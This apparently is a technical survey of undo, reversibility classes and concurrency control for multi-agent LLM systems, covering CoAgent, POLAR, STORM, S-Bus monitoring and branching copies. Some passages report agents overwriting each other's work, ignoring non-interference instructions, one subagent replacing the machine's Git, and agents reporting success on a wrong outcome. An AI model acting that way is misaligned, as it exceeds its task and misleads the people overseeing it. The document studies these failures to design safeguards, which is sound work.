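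Researchers in fault tolerance call this the output commit problem. Before a system releases a message to the outside world, it must guarantee that it will never need to roll back the state that produced the message. For crashes, the standard solution is to save enough information to reconstruct that state exactly before sending the message. For an agent, this information includes the model's outputs. Mraz and colleagues propose logging every model output and tool response, so that a restarted task can reuse them up to the point of failure instead of sampling new ones.

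With several agents, the mailing subagent's own log isn't enough, because the invitation names the hall and so also depends on the subagent that hired the hall and on everything that subagent relied on. All of that has to be safe before the invitation goes out.

Mistakes are harder to deal with than crashes. After a crash, the company can replay a complete log to get the same run back, but replaying the log after a mistake repeats the mistake. The only full protection against mistakes is to hold the message until somebody has checked the work behind it.

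*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to hold back such actions without interrupting the user each time. NaSh is a design for a command shell in which a language model writes code to carry out a user's request. The shell blocks calls to outside services unless the user allows them, because they are hard to undo and may leak private data. The paper suggests that the shell postpone each call, along with any code that needs its result, and run the rest. It would ask the user only when every remaining part of the program was waiting for a call. According to the paper, a data-analysis script with four calls would need one request for permission instead of four.

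While an action waits for approval, an agent can probably do less other work than a script can, because each thing the model writes can depend on everything before it. Running several subagents lets some work continue. For example, the catering subagent can compare menus while the mailing subagent waits for approval.

### Try, confirm or cancel

Some services let a customer hold something before buying it. An orchestrator can use such holds to coordinate several services, in a pattern called try-confirm-cancel:

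1. **Try.** The orchestrator asks each service for a provisional reservation.
2. **Confirm.** If every service agrees, the orchestrator tells each one to make its reservation final.
3. **Cancel.** If any service refuses, the orchestrator releases the other reservations, or lets them expire.

Cancelling a hold is usually cheaper than reversing a sale, and anyone who looks at the booking can see it isn't final. But a hold still affects other people. If a subagent reserves the last five rooms, a customer who wants three is turned away, just as if the subagent had bought them.

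Databases that belong to one organisation can use a stronger method, two-phase commit. A coordinator first checks whether each database can commit. Once a database replies that it can, it must wait for the coordinator's decision and can't back out on its own. If the coordinator crashes before sending that decision, the database may have to keep the data locked until the coordinator recovers. A hotel is unlikely to give a stranger's software that much power over its rooms, so it puts a time limit on the hold. The limit protects the hotel but makes a mixed outcome possible, in which the orchestrator confirms the rooms but its hold on the hall expires before it can confirm the hall.

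If neither the hotel nor the hall offers holds, the first booking is final before the orchestrator can tell whether the second will succeed. Making both at once doesn't help, because either could still fail alone. If only one service requires immediate final bookings, the orchestrator can place holds on everything else, make that booking last, and then confirm or cancel the holds depending on whether it succeeded. With two such services, no order is safe unless at least one allows cancellation afterwards. Even with only one such service, the reply to the final booking may get lost, and the orchestrator then has to check whether the booking went through before it confirms or cancels the holds.

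### Classes of effects

These methods suggest four classes of effects: those the orchestrator can still hold back, those it can reverse exactly, those it can reverse only with some loss, and those it can't reverse. Two recent systems for checking an agent's actions in advance classify effects differently.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) defines five classes, from R0 for no effect to R4 for irreversible, and applies them to 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a score between 0 and 1. A person first describes how each tool's effects can be reversed and assigns a weight $w$ for confidence in that description. The score falls in proportion to any loss involved in reversal, such as a fee.

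| Class of effect | Workshop example | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be held back | An invitation waiting in the outbox | No separate class | No separate tier |
| Reversible | An edit to a private guest list, with the old version saved | R1 | $w$, provided any conditions for the reversal hold |
| Reversible at a cost | A room with a cancellation fee | R2 if the cost is known and limited; R3 if recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | $w \times (1 - \text{loss})$ |
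| Irreversible | An invitation that guests have received | R4 | 0 |

Effects that the orchestrator can hold back belong in their own class because it can choose to prevent them only before it acts. For example, an invitation is harmless while it is in the outbox, but sending it is irreversible.

Waghmare and Sufi count an effect as exactly restorable only when there is a full record of the earlier state, authority to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outside party that has seen, received or acted on the change. Perhaps few tools meet this standard. Of the 203 tools in their registry that have any effect, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. Sufi later reviewed a sample of 150 tools, including all 31 labelled restorable, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. The review classed only two tools as restorable. Of its 148 ratings, 75 matched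 the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. The review wasn't independent, so it can't settle which labels are right, but it suggests that a tool's class depends heavily on such assumptions.

The rule about outside parties is also ambiguous for a multi-agent run. If other subagents count as insiders, a change can remain "restorable" after five of them have built on it, but if they count as outsiders, almost nothing in shared state is restorable. A separate record of who has read each change would be clearer.

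POLAR works backwards from a proposed sequence of actions to find a way of reversing it. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\text{sequence}) = \min_i \phi(\text{step}_i)$$

POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. With full confidence in the description, a booking with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.9 and goes ahead, while one with a loss of 0.3 scores 0.7 and is blocked.

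Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, the average score rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. The largest fall was from 0.455 to 0.213, for one of the stronger models on the retail tasks. A likely reason for the falls is that customers often want something irreversible, and a system that refuses to do it fails the task. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, so they can't show whether the refusals were worth it.

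#### Disclosure of information

Both systems treat sending information out as irreversible, but they define such actions differently. POLAR gives a score of 0 to any action classified as an external side effect. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message, and users of their system can't lower that class. But they classify a change that merely triggers a notification by whether the change itself can be reversed, so moving a meeting could count as reversible even though every guest gets an email about it.

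Their strict rule for intended disclosure is a good default, but it hides differences that matter after a mistake. If an agent reveals a password, the company can make the disclosed password useless by changing it, but no later action can offset the disclosure of a guest's medical condition in this way. The password leak is closer to being reversible with some effort, although nobody can make the recipient forget the password.

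An action that looks like reading can also disclose information, as when an agent puts private data into the address of a web page it requests. So once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's system treats every later call that could carry data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action that served an attacker. Their system would have paused all 29, compared with 18 under a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. The whole difference came from web requests. In 1,209 harmless runs, their system required approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simple rule.

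One subagent may read the private data and pass it to another that makes the web request. Checking each subagent separately would miss this, so the check has to cover the whole run.

### The chance of undoing everything

POLAR's use of the weakest step is reasonable for finding a single action that blocks an undo, but it says little about a long run. Suppose a run has 200 effects, and the company can undo each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The weakest step looks fine, but the chance of undoing all of them is

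$$0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

On average, two effects would remain. If the orchestrator had divided the work equally among ten subagents, each subagent's 20 effects could all be undone with probability $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$. Someone who tested the subagents one at a time might find this acceptable and not realise how rarely the whole run could be undone. To have a 90% chance of undoing all 200 effects, the company would need a probability of about 0.9995 for each, or roughly one failure in 1,900.

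Real effects are unlikely to be independent. All 200 might be bookings with one company whose cancellation system works for either all of them or none. If it works 99% of the time, 99% of runs can be undone completely and 1% leave all 200 bookings in place. The average number of effects left over is still two. Many cancellations can also fail together if several deadlines pass before anyone notices the mistake.

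Dependence can also make a complete undo less likely. Cancelling an account may remove the access needed to request a refund through it. In an extreme case, every run might contain exactly two effects that can't be undone, in different places each time. Each effect would still be reversible with probability 0.99, but the company could never undo a whole run. So when each effect has a 0.99 probability of being reversible, the chance of a complete undo can be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. Testing each tool separately can't narrow this range, so developers would also need to test undoing whole runs.

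### What services would have to offer

Services already have a limited way to describe their tools to agents. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool can carry annotations that indicate, for example, whether it only reads, may destroy something, or interacts with the outside world. These annotations don't describe how to reverse an action, who may do so, what it costs or how long it remains possible. The protocol also warns developers not to trust annotations from an untrusted source.

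Waghmare and Sufi translated the annotations for 481 tools into their own classes, and the results differed from their registry for 118 tools. Ten tools labeled irreversible in the registry were annotated as read-only. The registry's labels are drafts, so not every mismatch is an error in the annotations, but it would be risky to base an undo on the annotations alone.

#### Declared inverses

Gyawali and colleagues propose that a service's developers provide an "undo" operation alongside each ordinary one. An orchestrator then wouldn't have to guess how to cancel a booking, but the developers would still have to state when the undo operation is valid.

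Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, which records successive versions of code. The documented way to undo an agent's commit is to move the project back one version. If a colleague has added another version since, this removes the colleague's version from the history and leaves the agent's in place. An undo that first checked whether the agent's version was still the latest would stop and preserve the colleague's work. In a similar database test, undoing the creation of a table deleted the table along with a row that somebody had added later.

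An inverse is safer if it changes something only when that thing is still as the agent left it. Mraz and colleagues want services to support similar conditions on ordinary writes, so that a write fails if something the agent relied on has changed.

#### Time limits

In the NaSh proposal, each response from a service includes an undo context, which contains the information needed to reverse the action and any limits on doing so. If a service calls others, it combines their limits with its own, for example by choosing the earliest deadline, and passes the result back. Suppose an events company books a hotel, a hall and a caterer. The hotel accepts cancellations until Friday noon, the hall until Thursday noon, and the caterer until three o'clock today. The events company would tell the orchestrator that it can undo the package until three o'clock today.

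This gives the orchestrator a deadline for checking the work. But a single deadline doesn't show that the rooms and hall can still be cancelled tomorrow, so passing back the full list would be more useful. The list should also include costs, since a cloud provider might shut down a machine but not refund the payment for it.

#### Tentative writes

Mraz and colleagues suggest that services make changes tentative by default, using try-confirm-cancel, or else provide compensating actions. Where possible, services should also give each agent a lightweight private copy to experiment on. They note that most services are designed for occasional, deliberate requests from people, whereas agents make many requests at once and may later withdraw a large share of them.

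It is unclear how long a tentative change should last. A short limit could cancel the work of a run that legitimately takes hours, while a long one would let abandoned runs tie up hotel rooms that other people want. Long holds mostly burden the service, so it would probably need to charge for them or limit how many each customer can have.

#### Identifiers for nested agents

The nested identifiers that Mraz and colleagues propose would also be useful outside the company. Suppose the hotel subagent delegates part of its search to another agent, and that agent books through a travel website. Each request would carry an identifier for the workshop, the hotel task and the smaller task within it, which the website would pass on to the hotel. The orchestrator could then ask to have everything under the hotel task reversed without knowing which agents or companies had been involved. The harness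 could also derive idempotency keys from these identifiers.

An identifier shows which task caused an effect, but not which other tasks relied on that effect. If the invitations name the hotel, they depend on the hotel task but carry the mailing task's identifier. Mraz and colleagues would therefore combine the identifiers with records of what each task read.

Services would also have to agree on what it means to reverse something. *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of research on compensation, found many different formal approaches but no accepted standard theory. If a hotel reports a booking as cancelled, it may have put the room back on sale, refunded the payment, or both. The orchestrator needs to know which before it tells the company that it has undone the booking.

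## Experiments with agents that edit the same live state

An agent that repairs a running service usually can't work on a private copy of it. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put two agents to work on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that keeps a set of programs running on them. A faulty update had left several services on a bad image (an image is the packaged version of a program that a machine runs). The repair agent had to find every affected service and restore the right image. The release agent had to prepare a canary for a service called geo, which is a second installation that copies the service's current image and takes a small share of its traffic at the next release.

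The agents' actions fell in this order:

1. The repair agent listed the cluster's services and found three with the bad image, including geo.
2. The release agent read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. The release agent created the canary with that image.
4. The repair agent replaced the image on the three services it had found.

Both agents reported success, but the canary was still on the bad image. The repair agent saw the canary in its final check but judged it to be outside the incident. If the repair agent had finished before the release agent started, the release agent would have copied the good image. In the opposite order, the repair agent would have found four bad installations instead of three. Neither order leaves the canary on the bad image, so the run isn't serializable. As with the deleted export in the Legacy example, each agent read something that the other then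 changed. They never wrote to the same item, so giving each agent its own set of items to change wouldn't have helped.

This mistake is easy to undo before the release, because the canary gets no traffic and anyone who notices the problem can change its image. But no alarm goes off during that time. After the release, the bad version answers real requests, and nobody can take those answers back.

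### How CoAgent orders the agents' work

CoAgent is a program that sits between the agents and the systems they act on, and every tool call passes through it. It gives each agent a rank at launch. The agents then work at the same time, and CoAgent is designed to produce the result they would have reached by working one at a time in order of rank.

Lyu and colleagues show that notifying every agent of every change can keep agents editing forever. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are both 8, and one agent must set $x$ to half of $y$ while another must set $y$ to half of $x$. Both read 8 and write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, each halves its number again, and this repeats without end. With ranks, only the second agent is notified. It reads the new value of $x$, which is 4, sets $y$ to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if the second agent had started after the first one finished.

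Reads follow the same order. For each item $o$, CoAgent keeps a list of the writes in order of rank. An agent with rank $r$ receives

$$M(o, r) = \text{the initial value of } o \text{ after all writes so far by agents ranked } 1, \ldots, r$$

If the repair agent has rank 1 and the release agent rank 2, the repair agent's lists leave out the canary, because the repair agent is supposed to have finished before the canary existed.

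CoAgent has three ways of producing the right value. It keeps old copies of things that are easy to copy, such as files. For a list of running programs, which it can't copy, it records the query's result after each write. For an arbitrary database query, it undoes the writes of later-ranked agents, runs the query on the live database, and notifies those agents, which then decide whether to make their writes again.

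An agent may also read an item before an earlier-ranked agent changes it. CoAgent then adds a notification with the new value to the reader's context, even if the reader appeared to have finished. The model sees the notification the next time it runs, and the reader can keep, revise or withdraw its work. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility of instead saving the model's internal state at intervals and rewinding it to before the outdated read.

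#### Writes that arrive out of order

Writes take effect immediately, since a live cluster has nowhere to hold them back. A write from an earlier-ranked agent can therefore arrive after one from a later-ranked agent. Suppose a quota starts at 100, agent A ranks before agent B, and B acts first. CoAgent's response to A's late write depends on what B did:

| B's change | Quota before A acts | A then sets the quota to 120 | Final quota |
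|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the quota to 150 | 150 | CoAgent records A's write but doesn't apply it, because B's write would have replaced it anyway | 150 |
| Adds 50 | 150 | CoAgent subtracts 50, sets the quota to 120 and adds 50 again | 170 |

The second case requires an inverse, and CoAgent makes each tool prepare one before it changes anything. Each tool has one part that saves whatever the inverse will need, one that makes the change, and one that reverses it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first saves the database's structure and all its rows.

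A payment or an email to someone outside has no inverse. CoAgent refuses such a call until every agent with an earlier rank has committed, then notifies the waiting agent that it can go ahead. An email therefore can't depend on work that an earlier-ranked agent may still change. The choice of ranks determines how long an agent waits. In the Legacy example, the mailing subagent could write to customers immediately if the orchestrator ranked it first, but would have to wait for the other two subagents if it were ranked last.

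Even the last rank wouldn't have saved the company from its mistake, because CoAgent waits for the other agents to finish, not for a person to check their work. The emails would have gone out before the company remembered its promise an hour later. CoAgent also deletes the saved material for an agent's inverses when that agent commits, so agents can use inverses to rearrange their work during a run, but a person can't use them to undo the run the next day. A company could keep the saved material longer, but it would then need a way to deal with everything that people and agents had since built on the run's changes.

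An inverse on a live system also can't undo the effects an action had before it was reversed. If an agent reduces a service to zero copies and CoAgent restores the old number a minute later, customers still couldn't use the service for that minute.

### Three assumptions about the agents

Lyu and colleagues prove that, once all the agents have finished and dealt with their notifications, the final state is what serial work in order of rank would have produced. The proof assumes that:

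1. Each agent would complete its task if it worked alone, in whatever order the tasks ran.
2. Agents act on shared state only through registered tools, the tools touch only the items they declare, and each agent takes in a notification before it acts again.
3. An agent that receives a notification correctly judges whether the change matters, and revises exactly those operations that depended on the old value.

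CoAgent can enforce much of the second assumption because the agent fills in a fixed form for each tool, and CoAgent builds the actual request from it. But somebody still has to declare correctly what each tool touches, which is difficult on a cluster, where one command can set off further changes that aren't specified in it. A general command line has no such declaration, so CoAgent can't let agents use one.

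Lyu and colleagues' solution is a separate agent, the ToolSmith, which can read the target system but not change it, and which builds new tools when the working agents ask for them. They started it with an empty library and gave it 71 cluster-maintenance tasks. It built 25 tools, 12 of which change something, and each of those 12 came with an inverse that could run. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, while agents with an unrestricted command line completed 45 and took longer. The researchers attribute the difference to clues the tools gave agents about what might be wrong. For example, a tool that lists ports can prompt an agent to compare them. So restricting agents to tools whose effects can be undone needn't make them less capable. But each task had only one working agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well the inverses work when other agents have also changed the system.

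A database needs no counterpart to the third assumption, because it never asks a transaction whether a conflict matters.

### Results on ten hand-built conflicts

Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from WorkBench, a simulated office with email, calendars and customer records, and five from AIOpsLab, which gives agents faults to fix on a real cluster. Neither benchmark has agents that interfere with each other, so the researchers wrote a second task to pair with each original and produce a known kind of conflict. They ran each pair ten times under each method, using the model DeepSeek v4 flash. A trial passed if the outcome matched the result of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

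The canary task was one of the ten. The last column gives the time for a single run of it.

| Method | Correctness | Average speed (serial = 1) | Average token cost (serial = 1) | Canary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | Reference | 1 | 1 | 50.2 s |
| No coordination | 13% of trials | About 1.5 | About 1 | 31.8 s, wrong image |
| Locking | Far above no coordination | 1.04 | Substantially higher | 53.1 s |
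| Optimistic control | Far above no coordination | 0.93 | 1.83 | 63.7 s |
| CoAgent | Within 5% of serial | 1.4 | 1.15 | 32.8 s |

Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial. In the canary run, both agents began by inspecting the cluster, so both held read locks on much of it. The repair agent couldn't change geo because the release agent had a read lock on it, and the release agent couldn't add a canary because the repair agent had a read lock on the list of services. The system aborted the release agent, which had to start again and then wait for the repair agent to commit.

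Optimistic control aborted an agent 0.95 times per trial. The release agent's first read of the cluster included all three services that the repair agent later fixed, so about 32 seconds of its work failed validation and was discarded. With CoAgent, the release agent received geo's new image, checked it and changed one field of the canary. It finished 6.4 seconds after the repair agent's write, compared with about 29 seconds under optimistic control.

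These results are good evidence that locking and restarting work badly for agents when conflicts are common. Because the researchers picked tasks that would conflict, the results provide little evidence of how common conflicts are, and the 13% can't be used to estimate how often uncoordinated agents succeed in ordinary work. The researchers also tested only two agents at a time, and CoAgent may send many more notifications with twenty.

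The remaining errors came from the third assumption. In 5 of CoAgent's 100 trials, an agent received a notification and misjudged whether it mattered. If the trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If each judgement had an independent 5% chance of error, an agent would get 20 in a row right only about 36% of the time. Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer of these errors.

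*STT-Arena* (2026) tested tool-using models in changing environments. One of the main failures was that models kept to their old plan after the environment had changed, for example by repeatedly trying a blocked route. Models also misread the cause of an error, or changed their plan without checking that the new one met all the requirements. CoAgent makes the first two failures less likely because it gives agents the name of the changed item and its new value. But nothing in CoAgent checks an agent's repair, so the third could still occur.

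### Subagents that share a parent

Lyu and colleagues define correctness for peer agents and explicitly exclude a parent's subagents. Any serial order is correct for peers because their tasks are separate, but the parts of a single task often have only one right order. In the Legacy example, if the mailing subagent ran before the database subagent, it would miss every customer who was about to move to Standard.

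An orchestrator could choose the ranks to match the order it wants, but its own rank would be a problem because it instructs the subagents before they start and uses their results after they finish. If a notification makes a subagent revise work it has already reported, the orchestrator may keep relying on the old report. One solution, apparently untested, might be to treat the orchestrator's planning and its collection of results as two separate agents, with the first and last ranks.

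In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three coding products, Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, on 354 tasks with subagents switched on and then off. Annotators read all 1,062 runs with subagents on and found 804 instances of coordination failure. The largest group, 267 instances, involved shared files or a shared environment, and 213 of these were concurrent writes. Because one run can contain several instances, annotators noticed this kind of problem in at most about a quarter of the runs. Average running time was longer with subagents on in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark.

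In one Codex run, after the main agent had written and built a program, a subagent replaced two of the program's files with versions that used a different layout. The main agent noticed and combined the two versions, and the final program passed its test. The harm was extra work, but an undo would have been awkward because the surviving files mixed both agents' decisions.

Some subagents made changes outside the project, which restoring the project's files to an earlier version would not undo. Two Claude Code subagents each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, so one continued working with the other's test data. In another run, a subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, and later commands in that run used the replacement.

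### A coding plan repaired after it failed

Mraz and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and the company Ververica, tested an arrangement in which a planner divides a coding task among workers. They used four tasks based on GitHub issues and two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which took turns as planner and worker. They averaged the results over five runs and compared four ways of scheduling the work:

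- Sequential work runs one part at a time.
- Uncoordinated work relaxes the dependencies between parts so that as many as possible run at once.
- Task-ordered work starts a part once the parts that the plan places before it have finished.
- Conflict-ordered work also puts any two conflicting parts in order.

The first task came with a diagnosis and a list of files to fix. Agents recovered from earlier errors even without coordination, and finished up to 2.4 times as fast as when they worked sequentially. The second and third tasks were weak tests of coordination, because every planner produced a faulty plan under every schedule.

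The fourth was the Django task, for which the researchers supplied a plan written by a person. Sequential work succeeded. Task-ordered work took about 40% less time but produced broken code. Besides the overwritten test setup, one agent removed an attribute that another agent's code still used. The second agent had started after the first one finished, as the plan required, but the plan didn't record that the second agent's part needed the attribute, so nothing checked whether it was still there.

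The researchers then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which identified the missing dependencies and wrote a conflict-ordered plan. The new plan produced correct code with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as sequential work. It took about 81% of the sequential time, compared with about 60% for the failed plan, so it saved roughly half as much time as the failed plan did.

The failed run and the second run together took about 1.4 times the sequential time. Repairing a plan this way is worthwhile if the plan will be reused, or if the orchestrator can keep the parts of the failed run that the missing dependencies didn't affect. The second run also can't start until the failed one is undone, and undoing it is much harder on a live cluster than in a code repository.

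### Repair by the agent or enforcement by the runtime

Mraz and colleagues disagree with Lyu and colleagues about who should guarantee a correct result. Mraz and colleagues assign this to a deterministic orchestrator. When it finds a conflict, it should invalidate the conflicting writes and every decision that depended on them. Any forward repair by an agent must then meet the task's invariants. In Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent, the agent decides whether a change to something it read matters. If it decides the change doesn't matter, its work stands without anyone checking that decision.

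The disagreement is narrower than it sounds because CoAgent also uses ordinary software to set the order, filter the reads, undo misplaced writes and hold back irreversible calls. It relies on the agent's judgement only to decide how a changed reading affects that agent's work.

The main argument for using that judgement is that most overlaps are harmless. If an agent has read a shared notes file and another agent adds a line to it, a strict rule could discard minutes of good work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) shows how strict enforcement can limit parallel work. Two coding agents each added a feature to the same project, and before they wrote anything, a program decided whether their declared changes could go ahead together. The share of pairs that passed rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, and the share that could be integrated rose from 65.6% to 96.7%. But the program was so restrictive that the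 agents mostly worked one after the other. The calls to the model also ran one at a time, so the experiment couldn't have shown a useful gain in speed.

Yang and colleagues argue against relying on the model alone to coordinate agents, because some conflict becomes almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and because nobody can inspect or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights. They also think database methods won't work without changes, because agents are unpredictable and their work is expensive to repeat. They want models and runtimes designed together.

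Experiments give some support to scepticism about coordinating agents through prompts. In *AgentRoom* (2026), agents shared a workspace and received a recommended procedure for claiming files and checking for updates. They often departed from it when a teammate stalled, although they still did better than agents with no coordination. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that agents frequently broke instructions not to interfere with one another, and silently overwrote each other's work.

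Liu and colleagues' own system, STORM, combines enforcement with repair. A manager agent gives tasks to several engineer agents, which all edit the same files. STORM records the version of each file an engineer reads, and accepts a write only if all of those files are still current:

$$\text{for every file } g \text{ the engineer has read:} \quad \text{version seen}(g) = \text{current version}(g)$$

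When STORM rejects a write, it returns the file's current text and a list of what has changed. The engineer decides what to do next, but it can't ignore the conflict. STORM also briefly reserves the file for that engineer, so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's writes.

On a benchmark of 16 code repositories, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, STORM's average pass rate was 82.5%, compared with 66.4% for a single agent, 63.8% for agents with separate copies, and 65.4% for agents that were only told to keep apart. With two other models, STORM's average per repository was slightly below a single agent's, though it passed more tests in total with all three models. Of these experiments, this one most resembles an orchestrator with subagents, and it suggests that strict checks needn't reduce performance much if an agent whose action is rejected gets enough information to continue.

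STORM's check still misses earlier writes whose inputs later change, which matters for undo. Suppose an engineer agent reads a settings file, writes a first module based on it, and is about to write a second when another agent changes the settings. STORM rejects the second write, but the first module is already in place, and the engineer has to realise that this module needs changing too. If the engineer had already written both modules and finished, STORM would never notify it of the new settings. CoAgent would, if the agent that changed the settings had an earlier rank.

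Both sides would benefit from better checks on the final result. For code, the obvious checks are tests, which must cover the combined work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases (2026)* reports that two agents working in parallel, each unaware of the other, jointly succeeded in only 38% of cases, even though they could debug against the benchmark's own tests.

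A reasonable compromise would be to let agents judge conflicts while their work is easy to undo, and to require an independent check before any irreversible action. CoAgent already makes irreversible calls wait for agents with earlier ranks, so an orchestrator could use that time to check the notifications that the waiting agent dismissed. A misjudged notification would then be more likely to lead to repeated work than to a wrong payment.

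### Reads that a monitor misses

All of these designs need a record of what each agent has read. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a separate paper from the proofs about concurrency anomalies, measured how much of this a monitor can detect. S-Bus is a server that holds the agents' shared items. It logs each item an agent fetches and its version, so the agents don't have to declare anything. It rejects an agent's write if another item that agent fetched has changed since.

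In one experiment, four agents planned a data system together, each writing one part and reading all four. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes were based on outdated readings, compared with none of 638 when it was on. The agents recovered from every rejection by reading again and retrying. Khan didn't measure whether the resulting plans were better. In another experiment, where all the agents wrote to one shared text, the check preserved every agent's contribution but made self-contradictory texts more common. All the resulting texts contradicted themselves, compared with 85.6% when later writes replaced earlier ones.

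Khan then compared the items agents mentioned in their output with the items they had fetched. In 73.9% of these mentions, the agent had not fetched the item in that step but was remembering it from earlier. The figure ranged from 51% to 84% across types of coding task, all with GPT-4o-mini. A monitor that looked only at an agent's latest tool calls would therefore miss most of what the agent relied on.

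Keeping the log for the whole session largely solves this problem, because an item that an agent fetched at step 5 is still in the log when the agent uses it from memory at step 12. With a session-long log, S-Bus covered 99.8% of the references that Khan counted. CoAgent and STORM also keep a record of earlier reads, so the 73.9% figure doesn't directly count against either of them.

It is harder to find out which of the logged items an agent used. Khan asked agents to list them, then had an AI judge and a human annotator check a sample of the lists. The judge rejected 32% of the claimed uses and the annotator rejected 49%. Khan concludes that the log covers less than 70% of genuine reads, but this doesn't seem to follow. A false claim means that an agent listed an item it hadn't used, whereas a gap in coverage would come from uses that agents failed to report. These checks didn't look for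 unreported uses.

A shorter list of reads would keep an undo from spreading to unaffected work. Khan tried to produce one by having a second model read each agent's output and pick out the items the agent had used. Depending on the model, it found 59% to 77% of the items the agents themselves had listed. An orchestrator that used only the shorter list to choose what to undo would probably leave some affected work in place, so the list seems more useful for deciding what to check first.

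Even a session-long log misses what subagents learn from instructions and summaries. The system would also have to log each message as a write by the sender and a read by the recipient to capture this information.

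## Experiments with private copies that are merged or thrown away

Agents can't interfere with each other while each has its own copy of everything it changes. Liu and colleagues note in their work on STORM that mainstream multi-agent coding systems give every agent a private copy of the project and combine the copies at the end. Before the copies are combined, deleting an agent's copy undoes its work.

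### Worktrees, snapshots and branches

In Git, a commit is a recorded version of a project, which people can still undo, and a branch is a separate line of versions. A worktree is an extra folder that belongs to the same repository but has its own branch. The agent edits the files there and commits its changes to that branch. To discard the work, the orchestrator deletes the folder and the branch.

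A new worktree contains only the files that Git tracks. In the Legacy example, Git didn't track the customer export, so a code subagent in its own worktree couldn't have deleted it. But agents in separate worktrees still share the rest of the machine, including its temporary folders, installed programs and any database they can all reach.

A copy at the level of the file system captures more, such as packages that an agent installs and files that Git ignores. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, a file system built to make such copies. BranchFS copies a file only when the agent first changes it, records deletions as markers, and reads every other file from the original project. Creating a copy took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000, and discarding one with a megabyte of changes took 0.9 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng timed only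 file operations and ran no agents, but these times are negligible beside a call to a language model, which they say takes 0.1 to 10 seconds.

Some databases can branch in the same way, storing only the differences from the original. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent finding a new crew for a delayed flight. It could try each possible crew in a separate branch, making dozens of updates per branch, and let a person choose between the results. They report that at the database company Neon, agents created 20 times as many branches as people did and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. *GitLake* (2026) describes a system at the company Bauplan that applies commits, branches and merges to large stores of analytical data. The system has run millions of jobs across hundreds of thousands of branches, and its developers see the merge as a natural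 point for a person to review an agent's changes.

### Copies for rival attempts

Deleting copies works best when they hold competing attempts at the same task, because the orchestrator needs to keep only one. BranchFS, which is designed for this case, makes the original read-only while copies of it exist. The first agent to succeed applies its changes to the original, and BranchFS then invalidates the other copies. This prevents merge conflicts, but BranchFS can't yet combine work from agents doing different parts of a task.

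Other systems keep unsuccessful attempts. In *SwarmResearch* (2026), an orchestrator gives each agent its own branch and worktree. A later agent can start from the original project, a finished agent's commit or a merge of several branches, so an approach that looked like a dead end remains available.

Li, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGit*, apply the same idea to the agents' own state, such as their conversations and tool results. If step $i$ of an $n$-step task has $x_i$ options, trying every combination from the beginning takes the first number of steps below. An agent that can return to saved states runs each shared beginning only once, which takes the second:

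$$n\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{i} x_j$$

Their test had one step that retrieved research abstracts and three writing steps with two possible prompts each. That makes eight combinations of prompts, so the formulas give $4 \times 8 = 32$ steps without saved states and $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ with them. AgentGit finished sooner than the three frameworks they compared it with. It used about as many tokens as LangGraph, the framework it is built on. LangGraph can already return to earlier states. The agents only retrieved and wrote text, so the test doesn't show whether AgentGit could undo changes to files or databases that other agents were using.

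### Merges that succeed and still break the program

When the copies hold different parts of one task, somebody has to merge them. Git compares the two copies with the latest version they have in common. Write $b$ for a passage in that common version, and $x$ and $y$ for the same passage in the two copies. Roughly, Git then applies this rule:

$$\text{merge}(b, x, y) = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } x = b \\ x & \text{if } y = b \\ x & \text{if } x = y \\ \text{conflict} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

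In other words, if only one agent changed a passage, Git takes that agent's version. Git doesn't check whether the passages still fit together. Suppose the code subagent deletes the function `legacy_price` because nothing uses it any more, while an invoice subagent adds a page that calls it:

| Part of the program | Common version | Code subagent's copy | Invoice subagent's copy | After the merge |
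|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of `legacy_price` | Present | Deleted | Present | Deleted |
| Call to `legacy_price` | Absent | Absent | Added | Present |

Both copies work on their own, and Git reports no conflict. The merged program calls a function that no longer exists.

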